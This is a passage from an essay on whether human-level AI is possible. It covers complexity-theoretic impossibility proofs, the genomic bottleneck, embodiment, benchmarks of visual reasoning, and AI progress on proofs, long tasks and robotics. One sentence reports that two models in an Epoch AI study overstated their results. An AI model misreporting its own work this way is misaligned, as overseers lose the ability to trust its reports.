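4. If the program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists. If repeated attempts all fail, none does.
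5. The learning method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since no fast method can do that, Dr Ingenia's method cannot exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts that the proof works if the method must succeed for every source of examples a fast program could generate. But human behaviour is one particular source, and it is highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and natural images have regularities that random dots lack. A method could succeed with human behaviour and fail with the artificial examples that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard. The proof establishes only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

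Guerzhoy exposes the proof's error by applying it to photographs instead of human behaviour. The proof uses no facts about people, so it would also show that computers cannot learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Computers have done this well since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell pictures with an average brightness above 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, from darker ones.

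He compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of that type are hard in general. Some are easy, such as those where each condition involves only two unknowns. Engineers can also give a learning system an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. Networks that look for the same features in every part of an image learn from photographs much more easily than methods without this bias.

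Van Rooij and colleagues say that Dr Ingenia's ideal conditions make the theorem a reliable lower bound, because real engineers have worse data and less time. Guerzhoy replies that the theorem also makes her task harder in one way, because it requires her method to work on examples that have nothing to do with people. He reports that van Rooij thinks it matters that the examples are restricted to those a fast program could generate. These still include strings of symbols that no person would ever produce.

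A defender could try to repair the proof by arguing that some human behaviour is unlearnable because people can follow algorithms, including ones for encryption. Guerzhoy answers that people do such work with pen and paper, and that learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, the problem is no longer interesting, because another person couldn't predict the result either.

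Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. But ordinary language models are awkward for the theorem, because its standard for success is so low and they predict what people write far better than guessing does. Defenders can reply that NP-hardness describes how difficulty grows with n, so success at one length doesn't contradict the theorem. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't show that learning is infeasible at the lengths that matter in human life. Van Rooij and Guest nevertheless cited the 2024 paper again in 2026, when they described AI systems as decoys that cannot reliably approximate human cognition across domains.

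### Whether the arguments would rule out evolution and children

Evolution produced human intelligence, and children develop adult intelligence within about twenty years. An argument that implies either is impossible must contain a mistake.

If Landgrebe and Smith's premise about models applied to every process, evolution could not have produced the brain, because natural selection worked without a mathematical model of one. They can answer that the premise applies only to computers, whereas evolution and children are themselves complex systems. They do say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence.

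That answer doesn't help with their argument about a changing world. A child can draw only on what she inherited, what she has experienced and what she can perceive now. If the future were so different that none of this helped, she would fail whatever her brain was made of. If enough stays the same for her to succeed, a computer might use what stays the same too. Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why only a complex system could do so, and calling the ability intelligence doesn't explain it.

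Roli and colleagues think evolution can keep producing new things because organisms are agents that find new affordances, or opportunities for action, and useful discoveries can then become heritable. Programs in Avida, by contrast, could use only the opportunities that the experimenters had built into it. In their view, then, evolution and childhood pass the test because neither is an algorithm.

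But Roli and colleagues' objection to the robot with the coconut applies equally to natural selection, which has no foresight either. Feathers probably kept animals warm before any animal used them to fly, and no organism had to foresee flight. If blind variation can find uses that nobody has listed, a blind search doesn't need a list. Roli and colleagues could reply that the physical world contains possibilities that a simulation leaves out. This is a good reply about Avida, but a robot also acts in the physical world, so to exclude it they have to rely on the claim that it has no goals of its own.

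The theorem about learning does not strictly cover evolution, which had no examples of human behaviour to learn from. But evolution could not have solved an equally hard problem by brute force. If each extra bit of information in a situation doubled the work, Cotra's 10^41 operations would be enough for only about 136 bits, roughly the amount in Dawkins's weasel phrase. Everyday situations contain far more than that, so evolution must have exploited the structure of the world.

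Children are a closer comparison, since they learn partly by observing other people. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that children don't start from nothing, because evolution gave them brains suited to the task. That is very plausible, but it means a suitable inductive bias can make human behaviour learnable, which is Guerzhoy's point. An engineer would then have to find a bias that works as well as the child's, and the theorem doesn't show how hard that is.

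## From 2019: what AI built without evolution or a body can do

A child's inborn biases have to fit into her genome, apart from whatever the egg cell and the womb contribute. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador estimated how little the genome could specify, and argued that training a neural network is not equivalent to the learning a child does. Engineers have since trained networks that prove theorems and write software, without using anything like natural selection. But these networks learned from text that people wrote, so their training may rely on what evolution produced rather than substitute for it.

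### The genomic bottleneck

Zador compares the size of the genome with the size of a complete list of the brain's connections:

- The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 letters. There are four possible letters, so each carries two bits. That makes 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes.
- The brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 connections in all.
- To say where one connection goes, the list has to pick out one neuron among 10^11, which takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits. The whole list would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, or about 460 terabytes.

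The list is therefore about 600,000 times too long to fit in the genome, even if the genome described only the brain. (Zador puts the gap at six orders of magnitude or more, slightly above what his figures give.) The genome of the worm with 302 neurons could hold such a list, because the worm's roughly 7,000 connections would fit into seven kilobytes.

A human genome can therefore hold only rules for growing connections, such as a rule that repeats one small circuit across the cortex. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. He suspects that it is useful, because rules that have to be short are more likely to work in new situations. He cites a lungfish with a genome over 40 times as long as ours as evidence that our genome could have evolved to be longer. This evidence is weak, because most of the lungfish's extra DNA consists of repeated sequences that probably do little. A later paper,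 *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), tests the idea on artificial networks by compressing a network's connections into a much smaller "genome". The network rebuilt from this genome performs well without further training.

Short rules can still produce a lot of behaviour. A colt walks within hours of birth. Deer mice of different species dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species digs like its biological parents. Zador explains that selection favours innate ability because a species that has 98 per cent of its adult ability at birth will outcompete one that starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to learn the rest, if both end up equally able. Learning is worth the delay only when it leads to a better result, as when a fruit-eating animal inherits a tendency to look for trees but has to learn where the local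 groves are.

When engineers train a network from random connections, the training has to replace both evolution and childhood learning. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for this training as "supervised learning". If he is right, it is unfair to fault a network for needing far more examples than a child.

Like Worden's speed limit, the bottleneck supports Turing's hope for a short program. The genome can hold only six times the 10^9 binary digits he wanted for his machine, and much of it is for other parts of the body, such as the liver and bones. Zador denies that a newborn's brain is a blank notebook, but his own argument implies that not very much in it can be innate.

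### Source code and training

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, draws the comparison differently in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He compares the human genome with the source code of a learning program, what a person learns in a lifetime with training, and the way an adult thinks with the trained system. In his comparison, evolution corresponds only to the engineers who write the code.

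Byrnes disagrees with people who expect an automated search to design an entire mind without its makers understanding it. He thinks automated search suits algorithms that need little computation to run and are too complicated to write by hand. A program that recognises trucks fits both conditions, because it can process thousands of pictures a second and depends on a great deal of detail about what trucks look like. Learning algorithms meet neither condition, because testing one may take weeks on a supercomputer and it works by a few general principles, such as that something seen once will probably turn up again. He adds that people invented all the well-known learning algorithms directly, and that the Wright brothers studied soaring birds but did not use an evolutionary search to design their aircraft.

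This has held up fairly well. Engineers wrote the learning algorithm behind today's language models, and its core takes only a few hundred lines of code, not counting general-purpose software libraries. But the trained models can learn a new task from a few examples in a user's message, and nobody programmed that ability. Byrnes granted that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned in some sense, though he doubted that this kind of learning would be enough alone. Training has done at least some of the design work he expected engineers to do.

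A few hundred lines of code also take up only tens of kilobytes, thousands of times less than a genome. The engineers' code mostly lacks whatever a newborn's brain contains beyond a general method of learning, so the trained model has to get it from the data or do without.

Byrnes's comparison suggests another reason why evolution was slow. Early humans had little reason to share ideas or listen to them until others were doing both. A learning algorithm good enough for science could therefore have existed in their brains for a long time without producing any science. Engineers can avoid this delay by giving a machine thousands of years of accumulated culture at once.

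### Squirrels, zebras and ghosts

The computer scientist Richard Sutton thinks that giving machines human culture is the wrong way to start. He is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argues that a language model learns to mimic people, so it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. A young animal learns by acting and finding out what follows, without anyone showing it the correct movement for each situation. Squirrels learn all about their world without going to school, and Sutton thinks that if we understood a squirrel, we would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence. His view is close to Brooks's, except that Sutton emphasizes learning where Brooks emphasized layers of reflexes.

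Patel objected that language models don't only imitate, because companies train them further by rewarding correct answers. By 2025 some models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that such a model has a goal when it looks for a proof, but answered that mathematics is different because a machine can calculate what follows from its assumptions, while it has to learn how the physical world behaves. The distinction is reasonable, but it implies a significant concession, that systems which began by imitating people can become excellent at one kind of reasoning.

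Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of the AI company OpenAI, replied to Sutton in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). A zebra can run after its mother within an hour of birth. It could not do this if it had to learn by twitching its muscles at random to see what earned a reward, so its brain must start with wiring that evolution found. Instead of running evolution again, engineers train a network to predict internet text. This gives its billions of connections a useful starting point, which later training by reward can improve. Karpathy calls this first stage "our crappy evolution". He thinks it produces something like ghosts, made from human writing, rather than animals. These ghosts might always remain unlike animals and still change the world, just as aeroplanes changed it while remaining unlike birds.

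Karpathy is right that a zebra doesn't learn to run from nothing, but learning to walk that way may be easier than his example suggests. In 2022 Laura Smith, Ilya Kostrikov and Sergey Levine reported that a four-legged robot had learned to walk on real ground in about 20 minutes, starting from a random network. They gave it some help by choosing the reward and limiting how far its legs could move. A newborn zebra near a lion doesn't have 20 minutes to learn, which explains why zebras evolved to be born with the ability.

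In the interview *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), Patel raised the problem that the genome is too small to carry much knowledge (the genomic bottleneck), so evolution mainly passes on a way of learning, while training on text passes on knowledge. Karpathy partly agreed. He thinks that predicting text gives a network knowledge and also makes it better at solving problems, but that the knowledge may hold it back by leading it to rely on memory instead of reasoning. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep what he calls a cognitive core. It is unclear whether anyone can separate knowledge from problem-solving ability, since people also reason better about subjects they know well.

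The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who studies how children learn, emphasises what people contribute to these systems. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) tells three stories about intelligence, involving a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. At a public event described by the Templeton Foundation, she chose stone soup as the story for current systems and rejected the golem, a clay figure that comes to life and often escapes control. In the stone soup folk tale, strangers promise to make soup from a stone, and villagers add carrots, onions and meat until it tastes very good. The stone is the learning algorithm, and the added ingredients are everything that people have written, photographed and rated for it. In a 2025 interview with Tyler Cowen, she also discussed her view of AI as a cultural technology, something like print or a library, through which people use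 what other people know.

Gopnik is right that AI depends on what people contribute. But learning algorithms, unlike the stone in the story, add something of their own. Unlike a library, they can produce proofs of theorems that were not in their source material. We can also estimate how much they rely on human contributions.

### What a child hears and a model reads

Meta trained Llama 3, a language model it released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, according to Patel. A token is a word or part of a word, so this is roughly 11 trillion words. Researchers who study language learning usually estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, so the model was trained on at least 110,000 times as many words as the child hears. GPT-3 was trained on much less text, but *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate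 that a person would need 20,000 years to read it.

Some of the extra text a language model trains on gives it knowledge that no thirteen-year-old has, such as dozens of languages, tax law and organic chemistry. A fairer test limits the model to about as many words as a child encounters, and since 2023 researchers have competed to train the best language model on 100 million words or fewer. The winning models have learned most of English grammar but little general knowledge.

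Children also get information through their eyes. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in her first four years. If each of the two million fibres in her optic nerves carries about one byte a second, which is a rough guess, she receives about 1.2 × 10^14 bytes, about twice as many as 15 trillion tokens of text contain. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has used a similar calculation to argue that text alone is a poor source of knowledge about the world. However, a wall looks much the same from one second to the next, so most of those bytes add nothing new. And children born blind learn to talk well, so sight can't explain how children learn language from so few words.

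Evolution is the more likely explanation, and it must have helped mostly by giving children a better way of learning, including a sense of what deserves attention. The genome is too small to supply a large store of inborn facts instead. Its 750 megabytes would hold about 125 million words of plain text, not much more than a child hears by thirteen. The text used to train Llama 3 takes up about 80,000 times as much space. Engineers have not matched children's efficiency and have so far compensated with more data.

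### Learning without human examples

Human text describes the world as people with bodies have already interpreted it. They decided what was worth mentioning, divided the world into things such as chairs and threats, and wrote down what they had learned from experiences such as burning their fingers. One could therefore object that language models are no evidence of what engineers can do without evolution or bodies. *Language writ large* (2025) takes a similar view, holding that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, the connection between words and things that people get by sensing and acting. It suggests that some of the models' apparent depth comes from constraints inherent in human language.

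A direct test is to train an AI without human examples. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind described fully in 2018, was given the rules of chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, but no human games. It played against itself, starting with random moves, and its network learned from the results to predict which positions tended to lead to a win and to suggest better moves. After about 44 million games of chess, which took nine hours on many specialized chips, it was stronger than the leading chess program of the time. In Go it surpassed AlphaGo, which had begun by imitating human experts.

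AlphaZero shows that a machine can exceed human ability without human examples, and that starting from them can even be a disadvantage. It was given no expert opinions about good moves, but its network and search method were designed by engineers, who are products of evolution, as is true of every machine. Like a language model, it also needed far more practice than a person gets. Someone who plays ten games a day for thirty years plays about 110,000 games, and AlphaZero needed 400 times as many.

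Chess is also unusually convenient because its rules are exact, a computer can play a game in seconds, and the result is always clear. Karpathy calls Go essentially a harder version of tic-tac-toe and doubts that the same method would work on messy real-life problems. The robot that learned to walk shows that the method can work outside board games, but its engineers still had a simple measure of success. Nobody has trained a system with anything like the range of a language model without human text, so the objection still holds for systems with that range.

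This objection supports the embodiment argument less than it may seem to, because that argument requires the machine itself to have a body. If second-hand results are enough for a task, the task does not require first-hand experience, just as a male obstetrician does not need to have given birth. The objection also gives little support to the duration argument, since copying evolution's results skips its search. It does count against the claim that language models prove designers, starting from nothing, have found a shorter route to intelligence than evolution did.

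### Words for what a model has never touched

If second-hand experience has gaps, they should appear first in questions about bodies. Xu and colleagues asked two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate 4,442 English words as volunteers had. GPT-3.5 had learned only from text, while GPT-4 had also learned from images. Some questions were about feeling and imagination, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is or how easily one can picture it. Others asked how much people experience a thing through each sense, or through actions with the foot, hand and other body parts. The figures below show how similarly each model and the volunteers ranked the words, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

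| Median agreement with people | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and mental imagery | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and movement | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Both models scored above 0.90 on how pleasant a word is, but only 0.38 and 0.58 on the role of the foot and leg. The published version, from 2025, added two Google models and found the same order. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) summarise the study in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, saying that models agreed with people most on non-sensory features, less on sensory ones and least on movement.

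Supporters of the embodiment argument can fairly cite this, but mainly for the causal claim that bodies help cognition develop. GPT-4 improved most on features related to vision. Its agreement with people about how easily a thing can be pictured rose from 0.26 to 0.91, apparently because it had been trained on pictures. Its makers published little about it, so it may have differed in other ways too. Its ratings for touch and taste also matched individual people's ratings as closely as those people's ratings matched one another, although it had never touched or tasted anything. That should not have been possible if sense experience were a necessary part of this knowledge.

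There is more reason to think that text contains much of the missing information. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) reports that further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' performance on such questions. A few thousand ratings can't replace the experience of having feet, so they might be teaching a model to use what it has already read about them.

Language models may not match people on abstract words as closely as Xu's results suggest. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of a concept, with 21 language models as participants. It found a large and consistent difference between how people and models ground abstract concepts. Psychologists of the embodied school think people understand a word like "justice" partly through bodily feelings and remembered scenes. A model can agree with people about how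 pleasant justice is and still describe it differently when it isn't given a rating scale. But these differences are in what models associate with a word, and they don't show that models use the word badly.

### Simple questions about pictures

The more practical test is whether models fail at things that people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four that differ only in details. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They asked each of 18 models every question six times.

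The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but they got all four questions in a group right four times in a row for an average of only 85.8 per cent of groups. People working without tools answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly. That isn't directly comparable with either figure for the models, because nobody asked people the same question repeatedly. But someone who is right 90.8 per cent of the time would get four separate questions right only about 68 per cent of the time, so the models are not obviously less reliable than people.

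Across all 18 models, 73 per cent of wrong answers were mistakes in visual perception, most often misjudging a position, direction or path, or miscounting objects. People did best on questions about vision and worst on arithmetic, symbols and reasoning, while the models showed the reverse order. More thinking time helped the models with symbols but hardly at all with pictures. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was set to think less, its rate of consistent success fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent on mathematical questions, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent on visual ones.

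This looks like Moravec's paradox, and the objection about biased samples applies here too. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, that most people could answer, and that would make a failure seem absurd. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another collection of picture questions, has even stricter criteria. Three people must answer each question correctly, and the researchers remove questions that models have mastered. Such tests show that things that are easy for people can still be hard for models, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

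The missing body is also probably not the cause of these errors, because newer models are closing the gap with no more of a body than their predecessors had. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was consistently right on 73.9 per cent of the groups of visual questions, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra on 90.2 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 30.5 per cent in version 5.1 to 62.4 per cent in version 5.2. The kittens in Held and Hein's drum learned to judge depth by moving about, so models that learn from still pictures may well lack something, but better training on images evidently supplies much of it.

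### Proofs, long tasks and dirty dishes

Models that miscount coffee mugs have also solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. Kelly and colleagues cite two of them as examples of AI's uneven abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed. The models had been trained on a great deal of human mathematics, but they could not have copied these proofs because nobody had written them down.

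Models can also complete longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that this length had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, on harder tasks. The tasks require planning, noticing mistakes and changing course, which Dreyfus and Brooks both thought a disembodied symbol-user would do badly. But most of them involve software, so the work takes place entirely in text and the results are easy to check.

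AI performs worse when its work can't be checked quickly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results. A body would hardly have helped, since the human inventors also worked at computers. The difficulty is closer to the one that the duration argument emphasises, finding a good design when each trial is expensive and its result is hard to interpret. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

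Household robots are much further behind. Machines can now load a dishwasher, which Zador said in 2019 that none could do. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, though they often needed more than one attempt. That year, the company 1X also began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid household robot, planning to have employees operate it remotely for chores it hadn't learned. Robots may have improved since.

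Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that humanoid robots will stay clumsy as long as they learn mainly from video. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. In one experiment, a person with numbed fingertips took several times as long to light a match, though their eyes and muscles worked normally. Recordings of touch are scarce because people had no reason to make them, whereas they wrote plenty of text for their own purposes. If touch is the problem, engineers could build better sensors and record what they detect.

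### What became of the predictions

Brooks's physical grounding hypothesis has held up poorly as a claim about reasoning. Language models can write software, yet they do not get their knowledge from sensors of their own or express their goals as physical action. Their words may be grounded indirectly, through the people who wrote their training text, but if the hypothesis allows indirect grounding, it no longer gives engineers a reason to build a robot first.

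His claim that moving and sensing are the hard part has held up much better, at least for movement, but engineers have not followed the order he recommended. The system in Physical Intelligence's robots started as a network trained on text and pictures from the internet, and only then learned to move. Zador also thought that a machine as intelligent as a mouse should come first, and that human intelligence might be only a small step further. But machines learned language and mathematics before anyone could build an artificial mouse, and nobody has tested whether reasoning would have been easy to add to one.

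The embodiment argument assumes that the full range of human abilities requires human thinking. AI can now prove theorems and write programs without it, but in 2025 it could not yet do the washing-up well in a stranger's kitchen. A defender can still hold the premise, since it concerns the full range, but would have to say which abilities require human thinking and why. Touch and movement are the most plausible candidates, but a robot with good hands might acquire those without a metabolism or an evolutionary history.

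Some defenders argue instead that the abilities machines already have don't amount to intelligence. *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), from a robotics group at Brown University, accepts that language models have by many measures passed Turing's test, but calls them sophisticated calculators for words and denies that language without a body is a sufficient test. A test in words does leave out physical tasks. But calculators do get sums right, and calling a model a calculator doesn't identify anything it will fail to do.

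None of these results shows that a machine thinks by the same mechanism as a person. If anything, they suggest that it doesn't, because people and models find different questions hard and describe abstract ideas differently. A defender of the constitutive claim, that bodily activity is part of human cognition, can accept every score in this section. The scores also don't show whether a machine has experience. Xu's ratings come closest, since they concern what it is like to encounter things such as flowers and kicks, but a system without experience could learn from text how people answer.
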